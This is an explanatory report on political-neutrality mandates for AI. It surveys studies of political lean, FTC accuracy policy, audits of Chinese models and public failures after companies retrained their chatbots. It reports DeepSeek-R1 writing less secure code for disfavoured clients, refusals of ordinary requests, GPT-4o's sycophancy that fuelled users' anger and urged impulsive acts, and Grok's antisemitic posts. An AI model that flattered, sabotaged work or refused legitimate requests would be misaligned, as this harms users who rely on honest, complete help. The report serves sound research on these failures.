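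The truth-seeking principle clearly means following the evidence. Ideological neutrality is closest to taking no side, since it bars developers from deliberately encoding partisan judgments but doesn't require equal space for anyone. The company policies quoted in *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) also differ. xAI advertises Grok as "the truth-seeking AI assistant", which suggests following the evidence. Anthropic wants Claude to be "unbiased and even-handed", which is closer to treating the two sides equally. OpenAI's rules forbid steering users toward an agenda, and they count omitting viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics as steering, so a model under those rules can't stay neutral by keeping quiet. Meta wants its Llama models to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue", and whether that produces false balance depends on what Meta counts as contentious.

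### What happened when researchers trained for truth

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether, conversely, training for truth creates a political lean. They trained reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, to rate true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: facts about people and things from Wikipedia, school science, questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by other models. They started from Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights.

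The researchers then had each reward model score 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 had written a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement for each pair, on the same topic and in a similar style and length. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. Larger models usually leaned further left.

One possible explanation is that the "facts" were themselves political. The researchers found political content in about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and under 1% of the others, including 35 science questions about climate change. They removed this material before the training runs that produced the 11-of-12 result. Style could also explain the lean. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a model could learn to score statements containing it lower. To test this, the researchers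 trained a very simple model that uses only three-word sequences. It showed the same lean on the facts written by other models, so style may explain that dataset, but it showed no clear pattern on the other three.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) offers a third explanation, that honesty about science puts a model on the liberal side of issues such as climate and public health. The topic-by-topic results from Fulay and colleagues don't fit this well. Adding each topic's coefficient to the overall one in their regression gives a lean, in units of reward, of −0.23 (left) on labor unions, only −0.07 on climate change, +0.03 (right) on taxes and +0.15 on the death penalty. The largest lean is on labor unions, where no scientific consensus could account for it.

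The left lean may predate the training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled six datasets that developers had used to train three families of open models. In The Pile, the text collection behind the Pythia models, left-leaning documents were 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. Across all six datasets, the ratio ranged from 1.66 to about 6.3. The classifier missed left-leaning news articles more often than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance could be larger. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated at 0.88 with the stances of the models, and most base models already showed the pattern. This is only a correlation over a handful of issues, but it makes pretraining a likely source of the lean.

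Fulay and colleagues did not compare training for truth with training for some other goal, so their experiment can't show whether the political bias came from the truth data or from what the Pythia models had learned earlier. They say future work should find out whether optimizing for truth produces more or less political bias than other objectives. Their method also has a limit that Tam identifies in political questionnaires, because a choice between a left and a right statement leaves no room for a balanced answer. The internal scores of Tam's small Llama model leaned slightly Republican, although its written replies were balanced.

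The 2024 result is good evidence that developers can't assume a factual dataset has no political effect, but poor evidence that truth itself leans left. It also covers only the reward models, since the study never used them to train a chatbot.

### Whether training for balance makes models less accurate

There is little evidence on whether training a model to comply with a political neutrality mandate makes it less factually accurate. No published experiment seems to have trained a model for political balance and then measured its accuracy on science or history.

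The closest evidence comes from the consistency training by Phan and colleagues, which made a Qwen model far more even-handed. They argue that their method affects only the contested gap between left-leaning and right-leaning framings and leaves consensus positions alone. But their reward for open questions is based on balance and substance, not truth. If the training included a question about climate change and the judge rated an accurate, useful answer as mildly left-slanted, that answer would receive half the reward of an equally useful answer midway between the left and right samples. The judge's guidelines penalize cherry-picking and one-sided skepticism, which might protect the accurate answer, but the main results include no factual test of whether they did.

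Phan and colleagues concede that the midpoint on a policy issue is not necessarily the consensus position. Similarly, the midpoint between a correct factual claim and a false one is usually false.

Other experiments give only indirect evidence. The balanced economics training by Graham and colleagues barely affected GPT-4.1's math, but math has no partisan sides, so this is little evidence about accuracy on vaccines. Their food-safety experiment is more worrying because a change of tone alone made the model worse at contradicting false beliefs.

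*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested directly for false balance, though in models not trained for neutrality. It asked three open models with seven or eight billion parameters about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and collected 135,000 answers. The user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly skeptical or strongly skeptical. If the models tended to please the user, skeptics should have gotten vaguer answers.

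The models mostly didn't weaken their factual claims when users were skeptical. On climate, Llama used almost three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly skeptical. Qwen asserted it somewhat more, in a softer tone, and Mistral barely changed. On vaccines, however, Llama's rebuttals of myths became slightly weaker under pressure. Over five turns of mounting skepticism about climate, Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated plain facts less firmly. The main measure counts kinds of wording, which is a rough guide to whether an answer is right. A judge scoring the single-turn answers from 0 to 3 found almost no change.

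These results show that small models can hold a scientific position against a doubtful user without special training, so a vendor whose retrained model began to hedge on evolution could not easily blame the limits of the technology. Running Cheon's questions before and after neutrality training would be an easy test for side effects. It would need to include the vaccine questions and the longer conversations, since a single climate question would have missed both of Llama's weak spots.

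### The argument that neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that neutrality is an impossible aim for several reasons. Neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, and the center of the spectrum is also a political position. Silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even stating a fact can look like a recommendation. If a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take that figure as an endorsement. Developers also train models on text and ratings from people with political views. Finally, models choose words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

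They also point out that nobody can reliably judge neutrality afterward, because evaluators can't foresee all of a decision's consequences or directly observe the decision-maker's intent. This complicates the US order's ban on intentional bias, since an agency would have to infer intent from training documents.

Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways to approximate it, each with a drawback. Refusing to answer is fair to both sides but doesn't help the person asking. Presenting all reasonable views is informative, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and giving weak ones equal weight misleads people. Fisher and colleagues add that the quality of information may differ between political camps, in which case a model that draws equally on both could become less reliable.

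One of the eight, which they call uniform neutrality, avoids most of this conflict. If M(x | K) is the model's answer to question x from a user with characteristics K, and L describes a different user, the requirement is

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L).

A Republican and a Democrat who ask the same question should get about the same answer. A model can meet this condition whether it tells both of them that humans are warming the planet or tells both something false, so the condition should be paired with an accuracy test.

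*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) supports the case for approximating neutrality. It defines a neutral answer as one that people on both sides approve of, and a large user study found that such answers exist even on very contentious issues. Replacing an answer written for one side with a balanced one reduced approval by less than 10%. But approval isn't the same as accuracy, since a vague answer about vaccines might please more people than a correct one.

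Hagendorff goes further than Fisher and colleagues, arguing that training a model to be harmless and honest necessarily makes it lean left, because avoiding harm, including everyone and respecting evidence are left-leaning values. He adds that giving false or fringe claims equal weight would make a model look more neutral but would also make it less honest. He is right about this, and it is the best argument against reading neutrality as equal space. His claim that the lean is inevitable is weaker. He notes that a conservative version of alignment might stress loyalty, authority or sanctity, and that developers leave these out. If they could have included them, the lean is partly a choice. The move toward the center in Phan and colleagues' model also suggests that training can reduce the lean, but whether this made the model less accurate is untested.

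### The federal complaint about state laws

The US government has made the opposite complaint, that rules against discrimination push models away from the truth. Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain how its main statute applies when developers alter outputs to satisfy state law. An OMB memorandum issued that month lets agencies ask vendors about any changes they made to comply with a government other than the federal one, which would include Colorado's as well as China's.

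The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published on July 1, 2026, assumes that consumers expect accurate output. A company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal may therefore be deceiving them, even if it does so to obey a state law. It might avoid the charge by being truthful about what it designed its model to do. The FTC's example is Colorado's "recently revised" AI act. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the state has already repealed its original ban on "algorithmic discrimination", so the dispute now concerns the replacement.

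The proposal isn't in force. The commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on it, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), and comments closed on July 31. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since. Even a final statement would only announce how the agency interprets its existing statute. It would not by itself repeal Colorado's law, and a court could reject the interpretation.

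Critics dispute the FTC's AI policy proposal on both legal and factual grounds. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the digital rights group EFF in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not decide what is true. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, says the proposal doesn't identify any deceived consumers, and cites a Supreme Court ruling that gave video games full free-speech protection. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, rejects the assumption that correcting bias makes a system less accurate.

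The answer depends largely on what the system is supposed to be accurate about. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool to predict whom its managers would have picked in the past, and those managers discriminated. Correcting for that discrimination would make the tool worse at predicting their choices but possibly better at finding good employees. The FTC's complaint would be fair, however, if a chatbot misstated a crime statistic to avoid offending anyone.

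The experiments don't settle which case is more common. Small models lost coherence in the stereotype experiments, which gives the FTC some support, but nobody has tested a model before and after training to comply with Colorado's law. By the FTC's reasoning, a vendor that trained its model to present settled science as an open debate, in order to look neutral to a federal buyer, would also be steering consumers away from the accurate answer.

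## Audits of Chinese models used abroad

No published study seems to have compared a commercial model before and after its developer trained it to comply with a law. Audits of Chinese models are the nearest substitute. Their developers work under China's 2023 measures, and several release their weights, so outsiders can test the models. Most audits test how the models answer questions about Chinese politics, which is the behavior the measures target. A few test for side effects on unrelated tasks, and the best known of these is CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1.

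### The code security study

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as databases and cryptography, and ran each task under 121 versions of a system prompt. The plain version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. The others added a client, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These details were irrelevant to the tasks. Each model got five tries at each combination, for a total of 30,250 prompts. CrowdStrike ran its own downloaded copy of the 671-billion-parameter R1, so filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results. A judge model scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

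CrowdStrike's main result was that the rate of severe flaws rose from 19% under the plain prompt to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. It also found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In a follow-up, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group with a sign-up page and an administrator's panel, but the site did not check who was logged in, so any visitor could open the panel. A website R1 built for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

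R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some of these cases the reasoning described Falun Gong as "a sensitive group" and still planned the whole program, but the answer was a one-line refusal. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must come from the model's weights. They are much better evidence of political training than the insecure code is.

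### How much weight the figures can bear

Each version of the prompt produced only 250 answers, so the Tibet figure represents 68 flawed programs, against about 48 for the plain prompt. If the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike tested 120 altered prompts, so chance alone should produce three or four such gaps. CrowdStrike doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons. Chance gaps would not be concentrated among groups that Beijing dislikes, so a cluster of bad results for those groups would be good evidence of a real effect. However, CrowdStrike published few of the numbers needed to check for such a cluster.

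The plain prompt is also a poor baseline because control systems are hard for anyone to program securely. The Washington Post's earlier account of the research, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, reported a flaw rate of 22.8% for control systems with no group or region named. If that figure and the Tibet figure come from the same run, mentioning Tibet added 4.4 percentage points, or 11 flawed programs. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in four.

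In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspected CrowdStrike of cherry-picking because it gave a flaw rate for one very specific Tibetan client but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. CrowdStrike's list of modifiers suggests that it tried Tibet in a dozen settings, or about 3,000 answers. That would be enough to show fairly clearly whether the region matters, but CrowdStrike did not publish the average flaw rate across those settings.

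The judge is another weak point. A human annotator scored 85 of the answers, and the judge agreed with the annotator on whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of them, so it was wrong about eight times. Errors at that rate matter mainly if they are more common for some prompts than others. That is possible, because a program for a Tibetan utility may well mention Tibet in its comments, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it hid such clues from the judge.

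Uren reports that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, soon cited CrowdStrike's finding as proof that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool against the United States. CrowdStrike sells security products, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the work, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

Nobody appears to have audited Chinese models used abroad for side effects of training them to satisfy legal mandates. The closest attempt is a test of Alibaba's coding model Qwen3-Coder by the company Hirundo. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), Hirundo found that the security of the code the model writes changes with the client named in the system prompt. Hirundo has released its own modified version of the model, so it isn't a disinterested party.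 As of 1 November 2026, nobody had independently replicated Hirundo's result, and the Qwen team had not responded.

### Whether the mandate caused the flaws

CrowdStrike suspects that compliance training gave R1 bad associations with certain names, a form of emergent misalignment, but offers this only as a possibility. Outsiders haven't seen how DeepSeek trained R1 to comply, and there is no copy of R1 without that training to compare. Several other explanations fit the same results:

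- **Sabotage.** DeepSeek could have trained R1 to give some clients bad code on purpose. CrowdStrike thinks this unlikely.
- **Uneven training data.** Code connected with Tibet may come from less experienced programmers. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* notes that R1's most secure code was for clients in the United States, which fits this account. It is less convincing for Falun Gong, a movement with no obvious body of bad code of its own.
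- **Ordinary associations.** R1 may write worse code for anyone that its pretraining text condemns. Its flaw rate for control systems run by the Islamic State was 42.1%, the highest reported, and no Chinese law is needed to explain why a model would link that group with harm. Chinese text would do the same for Falun Gong, before any compliance training.
- **Distraction.** A commenter on Slashdot suggested that an irrelevant detail makes a model waste its reasoning on what the detail means. R1's deliberations about Falun Gong look like this, although compliance training may be what made the name distracting.

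CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and found the same bias in its code, often in a more extreme form. This is hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's theory, because the smaller model barely censors anything. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tested it on 10,030 political prompts that R1 censors, and it censored 0.15% of them. If political training caused both behaviors, the smaller model should probably have lost the bad code along with the censorship. The associations could have passed to it without the refusals, but nobody has shown that they did.

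### What Chinese models leave out

The evidence of political suppression is much stronger. In their 2026 study *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, and DeepSeek refused about 36%. The other five refused no more than 2.8% of the time.

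The Chinese models' answers were also less accurate. About 22% of DeepSeek's were completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu checked in two ways whether regulation was responsible. First, the gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions about subjects that Chinese people may discuss in public. A general difference in quality or culture would have left the gap in place. Second, ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect. Pan and Xu say that neither check proves causation. ChatGLM's academic origins may also have made it more open.

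They report one case of apparent spillover, in which DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall. They suspect the reason was nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a larger study by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, found many more such cases. A CEIAS researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and entities, on topics from food to human rights. Claude scored how far each response gave Chinese official positions instead of answering the question.

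When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 began with a sentence about Australia and then turned to "the leadership of the Communist Party of China". Kimi did something similar in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. The country asked about made little difference. Answers about food and geography were normal except for Taiwan, where Qwen began its description of the local cuisine by saying that the island belongs to China.

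Article 4 of the Chinese measures doesn't require any of this. A model could describe how Estonia treats its minorities without discussing Chinese national unity. The models seem to have learned to apply the official line to subjects such as protest and opposition in general, much as the models Xue and colleagues studied learned to refuse anything that resembled a forbidden request.

China's approval process may encourage models to answer questions about other countries, such as Australia, with speeches about China. CEIAS explains that a provider must pass a 2,000-question test before launching a public service, and its model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions, which the companies probably write themselves. A speech about China isn't a refusal, so a limit on refusals alone would not catch it.

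CEIAS ran each question once and accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts. Some hosts may add system prompts or run altered versions of the models, so the results reflect what an OpenRouter user would see and can't show how much of that behavior comes from the models' weights.

### The language of the question

CEIAS repeated its test in Mandarin. These are the shares of answers on the ten most sensitive topics in which material about China displaced much or all of the answer:

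| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

A foreign buyer who tested GLM-5 only in English would have missed nearly all of the problem. Other evidence on language is mixed. Naseh and colleagues translated 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored, and R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found the opposite pattern on Taiwan's status, where DeepSeek's chat model passed five of ten questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament who also scored the answers, reads this as deliberate propaganda for foreigners. Ten questions are far too few to support that conclusion, and the gap between languages was only one question for the Qwen and Kimi models that Ko singles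 out.

*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that two Western models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus, also took Beijing's side more often when researchers questioned them in Chinese. Article 4 can't be the reason, since neither company trains its models to satisfy Chinese regulators. The more likely source is the Chinese text in their training data, which decades of censorship have shaped. Some of what audits find in Chinese models would therefore exist even without a rule for AI.

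### Downloaded weights and hosted services

People outside China either run these models themselves or use them through a service run by someone else, and they can encounter censorship either way. Much of R1's censorship is built into its weights, so it remains when people run the model themselves. Naseh and colleagues found that 97% of R1's censored answers were stock statements praising China's position, given without the model's usual reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training, censored only about 13% of the same prompts.

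In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested DeepSeek's own service on 646 topics that Chinese censors had removed from the internet. The service blocked or returned nothing for 1.9% of them. In another 11.1%, R1's reasoning discussed the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's key words. The much higher censorship rate that Naseh and colleagues found came from the full R1, not from distilled models as Qiu and colleagues suggest. A more likely reason for it is that Naseh and colleagues had kept only prompts that R1 censors, so their figures can't show how often R1 censors political questions in general.

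Two copies of the same model can also behave differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics. R1's answers stood out in every category, but the Amazon-hosted version's did not. On 100 sensitive questions about American politics, neither version stood out. Hosts choose their own settings and system prompts, which may account for the difference.

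*InfoOps Bench* (2026) separates the two layers for newer models. It measures how often a model complies with requests involving political claims, some harmless and some critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests and 18% of the critical ones. Kimi K3's compliance rate was 64 points lower for critical requests than for harmless ones, and Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts. A filter does this blocking, and a company could switch it off for foreign customers without retraining the model. For ten of the 19 models tested, which included Western models, the drop was less than ten points.

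Chinese developers have made different choices under the same law. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), reviewers found party-line framing in 94% of Qwen's Chinese-language answers to sensitive questions and 78% of DeepSeek's, but GLM's answers were mostly factual. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed documented abuses. It is therefore hard to predict from a mandate's text how far its effects will go, even for developers who answer to the same regulator.

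### Whether censorship passes to distilled models

Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers worldwide use it, so a mandate's effects could pass into models whose makers never had to obey it. DeepSeek used about 800,000 of R1's answers to make six distilled models from Qwen and Llama. Each censored at most 0.3% of the prompts that R1 censors, presumably because few of the training answers concerned Chinese politics.

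Naseh and colleagues then tested how few political examples it would take to make a model censor its answers. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, adding some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, and tested it on 200 other questions about Taiwan. With ten censored answers, the model censored its answers to 82% of the test questions, and with 30, it did so for 95.5%. When the ten answers all used one stock refusal, the rate was 98.5%.

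The censorship also spread to sensitive subjects other than Taiwan. As the number of censored examples grew, the model increasingly skipped its reasoning on questions about biology, chemistry and physics, because R1's censored answers contain no reasoning. Its scores on standard math and science tests barely changed, so ordinary capability tests would have missed these side effects. Of the audits, this one comes closest to a controlled test of a mandate's side effects.

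A distilled model can also keep political training from the model it started from. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find features that one model has and another lacks. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and another in a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 into Qwen3-8B. Strengthening or weakening the feature changed how much the models censored their answers. A company that starts from a Chinese model may therefore keep its censorship, whatever data the company trains it on afterward.

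### Retraining to remove it

The US search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer sensitive questions and released the result as R1-1776. The company identified about 300 censored topics and trained on 40,000 prompts in several languages. Perplexity reported that the model kept R1's reasoning ability. R1-1776 censored none of the 10,030 prompts that Naseh and colleagues ran on it.

They also used a workaround to get the original R1 to answer, then compared its answers with R1-1776's for accuracy. Two OpenAI models judged which answer in each pair was more factual. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer 58% of the time, and o3 chose it 62.5% of the time. One of R1-1776's answers described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1 marked both claims as false.

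A forced choice between two answers doesn't measure how often either model was wrong. But the result suggests that R1 withheld information it had learned, and that training it to answer freely may have made it somewhat less accurate. Rewarding a model for always answering can encourage it to invent details about people it has little information on. A rule that banned refusals on political subjects could have the same effect.

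*Refusal Steering* (2025) steered the activations of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of retraining it. The model had refused to say what young Chinese people think of their political system. After steering, it gave a balanced answer and did not swing to an anti-China position.

R1-1776 could also help settle whether R1's political training caused the security flaws in its code. If it did, retraining that removed the censorship might have reduced them. Running CrowdStrike's prompts on both models would test this. If the flaws persisted, political training could still be the cause, because Perplexity may have removed the refusals but left the associations behind. CrowdStrike's published results do not include R1-1776.

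### How one country's rule reaches users elsewhere

Open weights are the most direct route for Chinese models to reach users abroad. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. It also found that the models repeated misleading party narratives four times as often as American ones. ChinaFile (2026) argues that censorship is not deterring global adoption of Chinese AI. Other developers build products on the weights. Pan and Xu mention GeoGPT, an assistant for geologists built on Qwen, which raised concerns about censorship in a field with little to do with politics. A geologist using it might never learn which company made the underlying model.

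A developer may also train a single model to meet the strictest rule in any of its markets because that is cheaper than making one for each country. R1 fits this description, since people in Europe and America received weights with limits that only Chinese law requires. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect when the strict rule is European. Training one model for every market is a commercial choice, and Moonshot's use of a filter for part of its censorship suggests that companies can choose differently.

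Open-weight American models already carry American habits abroad. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for "American exceptionalism" in Meta's Llama and one that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. No government ordered either, but a developer in Nairobi who downloads gpt-oss-20b gets OpenAI's caution about copyright, whatever Kenyan law allows.

The US neutrality order seems less likely to spread this way, because it covers only what agencies buy and vendors can comply through a system prompt. A vendor could use a separate prompt for federal customers and leave the model unchanged for everyone else. If it instead retrained its main model to make sure it qualified for federal sales, any shift in the model's answers on crime or the environment would reach customers in every country.

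The European ban on sexual images is a better candidate, at least for image generators with open weights. Their developers have to build the refusals into the weights, and users everywhere get the same files. Few people abroad would object to a model refusing to make these images, since many countries punish them too. But the over-refusal would also affect users abroad, and a surgeon in Brazil could be refused a simulation that both Brazilian and European law allow.

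Conflicts between national mandates limit how far each one can spread abroad. One set of weights can't easily satisfy both China's rules on how models discuss Taiwan and the American demand that models answer truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. A developer that wants to serve both markets has to maintain separate models or control the contested behavior with prompts and filters, which can differ by country.

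## Public failures after companies corrected their models

CrowdStrike had to guess how DeepSeek trained R1, but Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic sometimes explain what they had changed when one of their chatbots misbehaves in public. Their explanations draw on training records and internal tests that outside auditors don't see. Since 2024 the four companies have described several episodes in which they adjusted a model to improve one behavior and users then ran into a different problem.

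The companies made these changes because they wanted friendlier conversation, more varied pictures, shorter answers or, in xAI's case, a chatbot less cautious about politics. No law required the changes, but the episodes are relevant to legal mandates because a developer complying with a statute would use the same tools.

A public failure is an example of spillover in a commercial product if the company trained the model toward one goal and something else changed as well. When the company only edited the system prompt, the usual failure is over-correction, in which the model follows an instruction too far or where it doesn't apply. Over-correction can do as much damage while it lasts, but it is not evidence about the effects of training.

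### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest case of training spilling over into unintended behavior. It explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. The rate rose again with GPT-5.4.

At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy". The Nerdy system prompt described a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt this personality with a reward that applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, and the reward turned out to favor mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

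Responses with the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The prompt asks for playful language, which alone could explain the difference, so OpenAI tracked goblin mentions over the course of training both with the prompt and without it. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The rate without the prompt started much lower, and it rose even though nobody had rewarded goblins in those responses.

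The habit then reinforced itself, because OpenAI uses some of its models' own answers as training examples. When it searched the examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

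As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding tool, never to mention goblins or similar creatures unless they were clearly relevant. This suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the model's weights. Wired reported on the instruction before OpenAI had explained it, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. OpenAI has since published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

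Later laboratory work helps explain why a habit trained under one prompt would turn up under others. For *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, researchers trained 120 versions of two small models, each under one of 15 system prompts, to mention goblins, flatter users, cheat on coding tests or reason briefly. They measured how well each habit stayed put:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

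Habits spread furthest when the training prompt left the model close to its default character as a helpful assistant. The distance from that character, measured before training, correlated with narrowness at 0.72 in a Qwen model and 0.59 in a Llama model. Earlier training also made habits spread further. When the researchers first taught a model about goblins with no system prompt and then repeated the training under a special one, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. OpenAI's mentor is arguably close to a helpful assistant, and its models had been through several rounds of training, but nobody has made these measurements on those models.

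If a vendor serves a government through a special system prompt and rewards the model for good behavior under that prompt, its other customers may get some of that behavior too. OpenAI could easily count mentions of goblins once it looked for them, but a drift toward vagueness or toward one political party would be harder to measure because there is no single word to search for.

### GPT-4o's flattery

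OpenAI's earlier and more serious failure also came from rewards. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o with changes aimed at "improving the model's default personality", a phrase quoted in a user's complaint on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*. The new version flattered people. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

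The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery.

A small example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose training scores each answer as

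(1 − w) × P + w × U,

where P is the primary reward, U is the predicted approval of users and w is the share given to approval. A candid answer gets P = 0.8 and U = 0.5, and a flattering one gets P = 0.6 and U = 0.9. The candid answer wins as long as w is below one third. Above that, the flattering one wins, and every training step makes flattery more common, although nobody has set out to reward it and the primary reward still prefers candor.

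OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that separated the effects of the changes, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It is much less uncertain that the fault came from training, because the company removed it by restoring the previous model.

OpenAI's tests had not caught the sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, which is unsurprising because the training had just pushed the model toward answers that users like. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks, though its published rules for its models discourage flattery. It launched the update because of the users' positive reactions and later said this was the wrong decision. It has since said that it will treat personality problems, like safety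 problems, as grounds for blocking a launch, and that it will add a sycophancy test.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

The stated aim of changing Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was political. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), he asked users of his social network X for politically incorrect but true facts to use in training. The replies included claims that secondhand smoke is not real. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI changed Grok's published system prompt to tell it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims.

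On July 8, Grok named Adolf Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate", adopted the name "MechaHitler" and disparaged people with Jewish surnames. According to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which US lawmakers sent to Musk, Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. eWeek reported that a Turkish court restricted access to Grok's content after the chatbot insulted the country's president.

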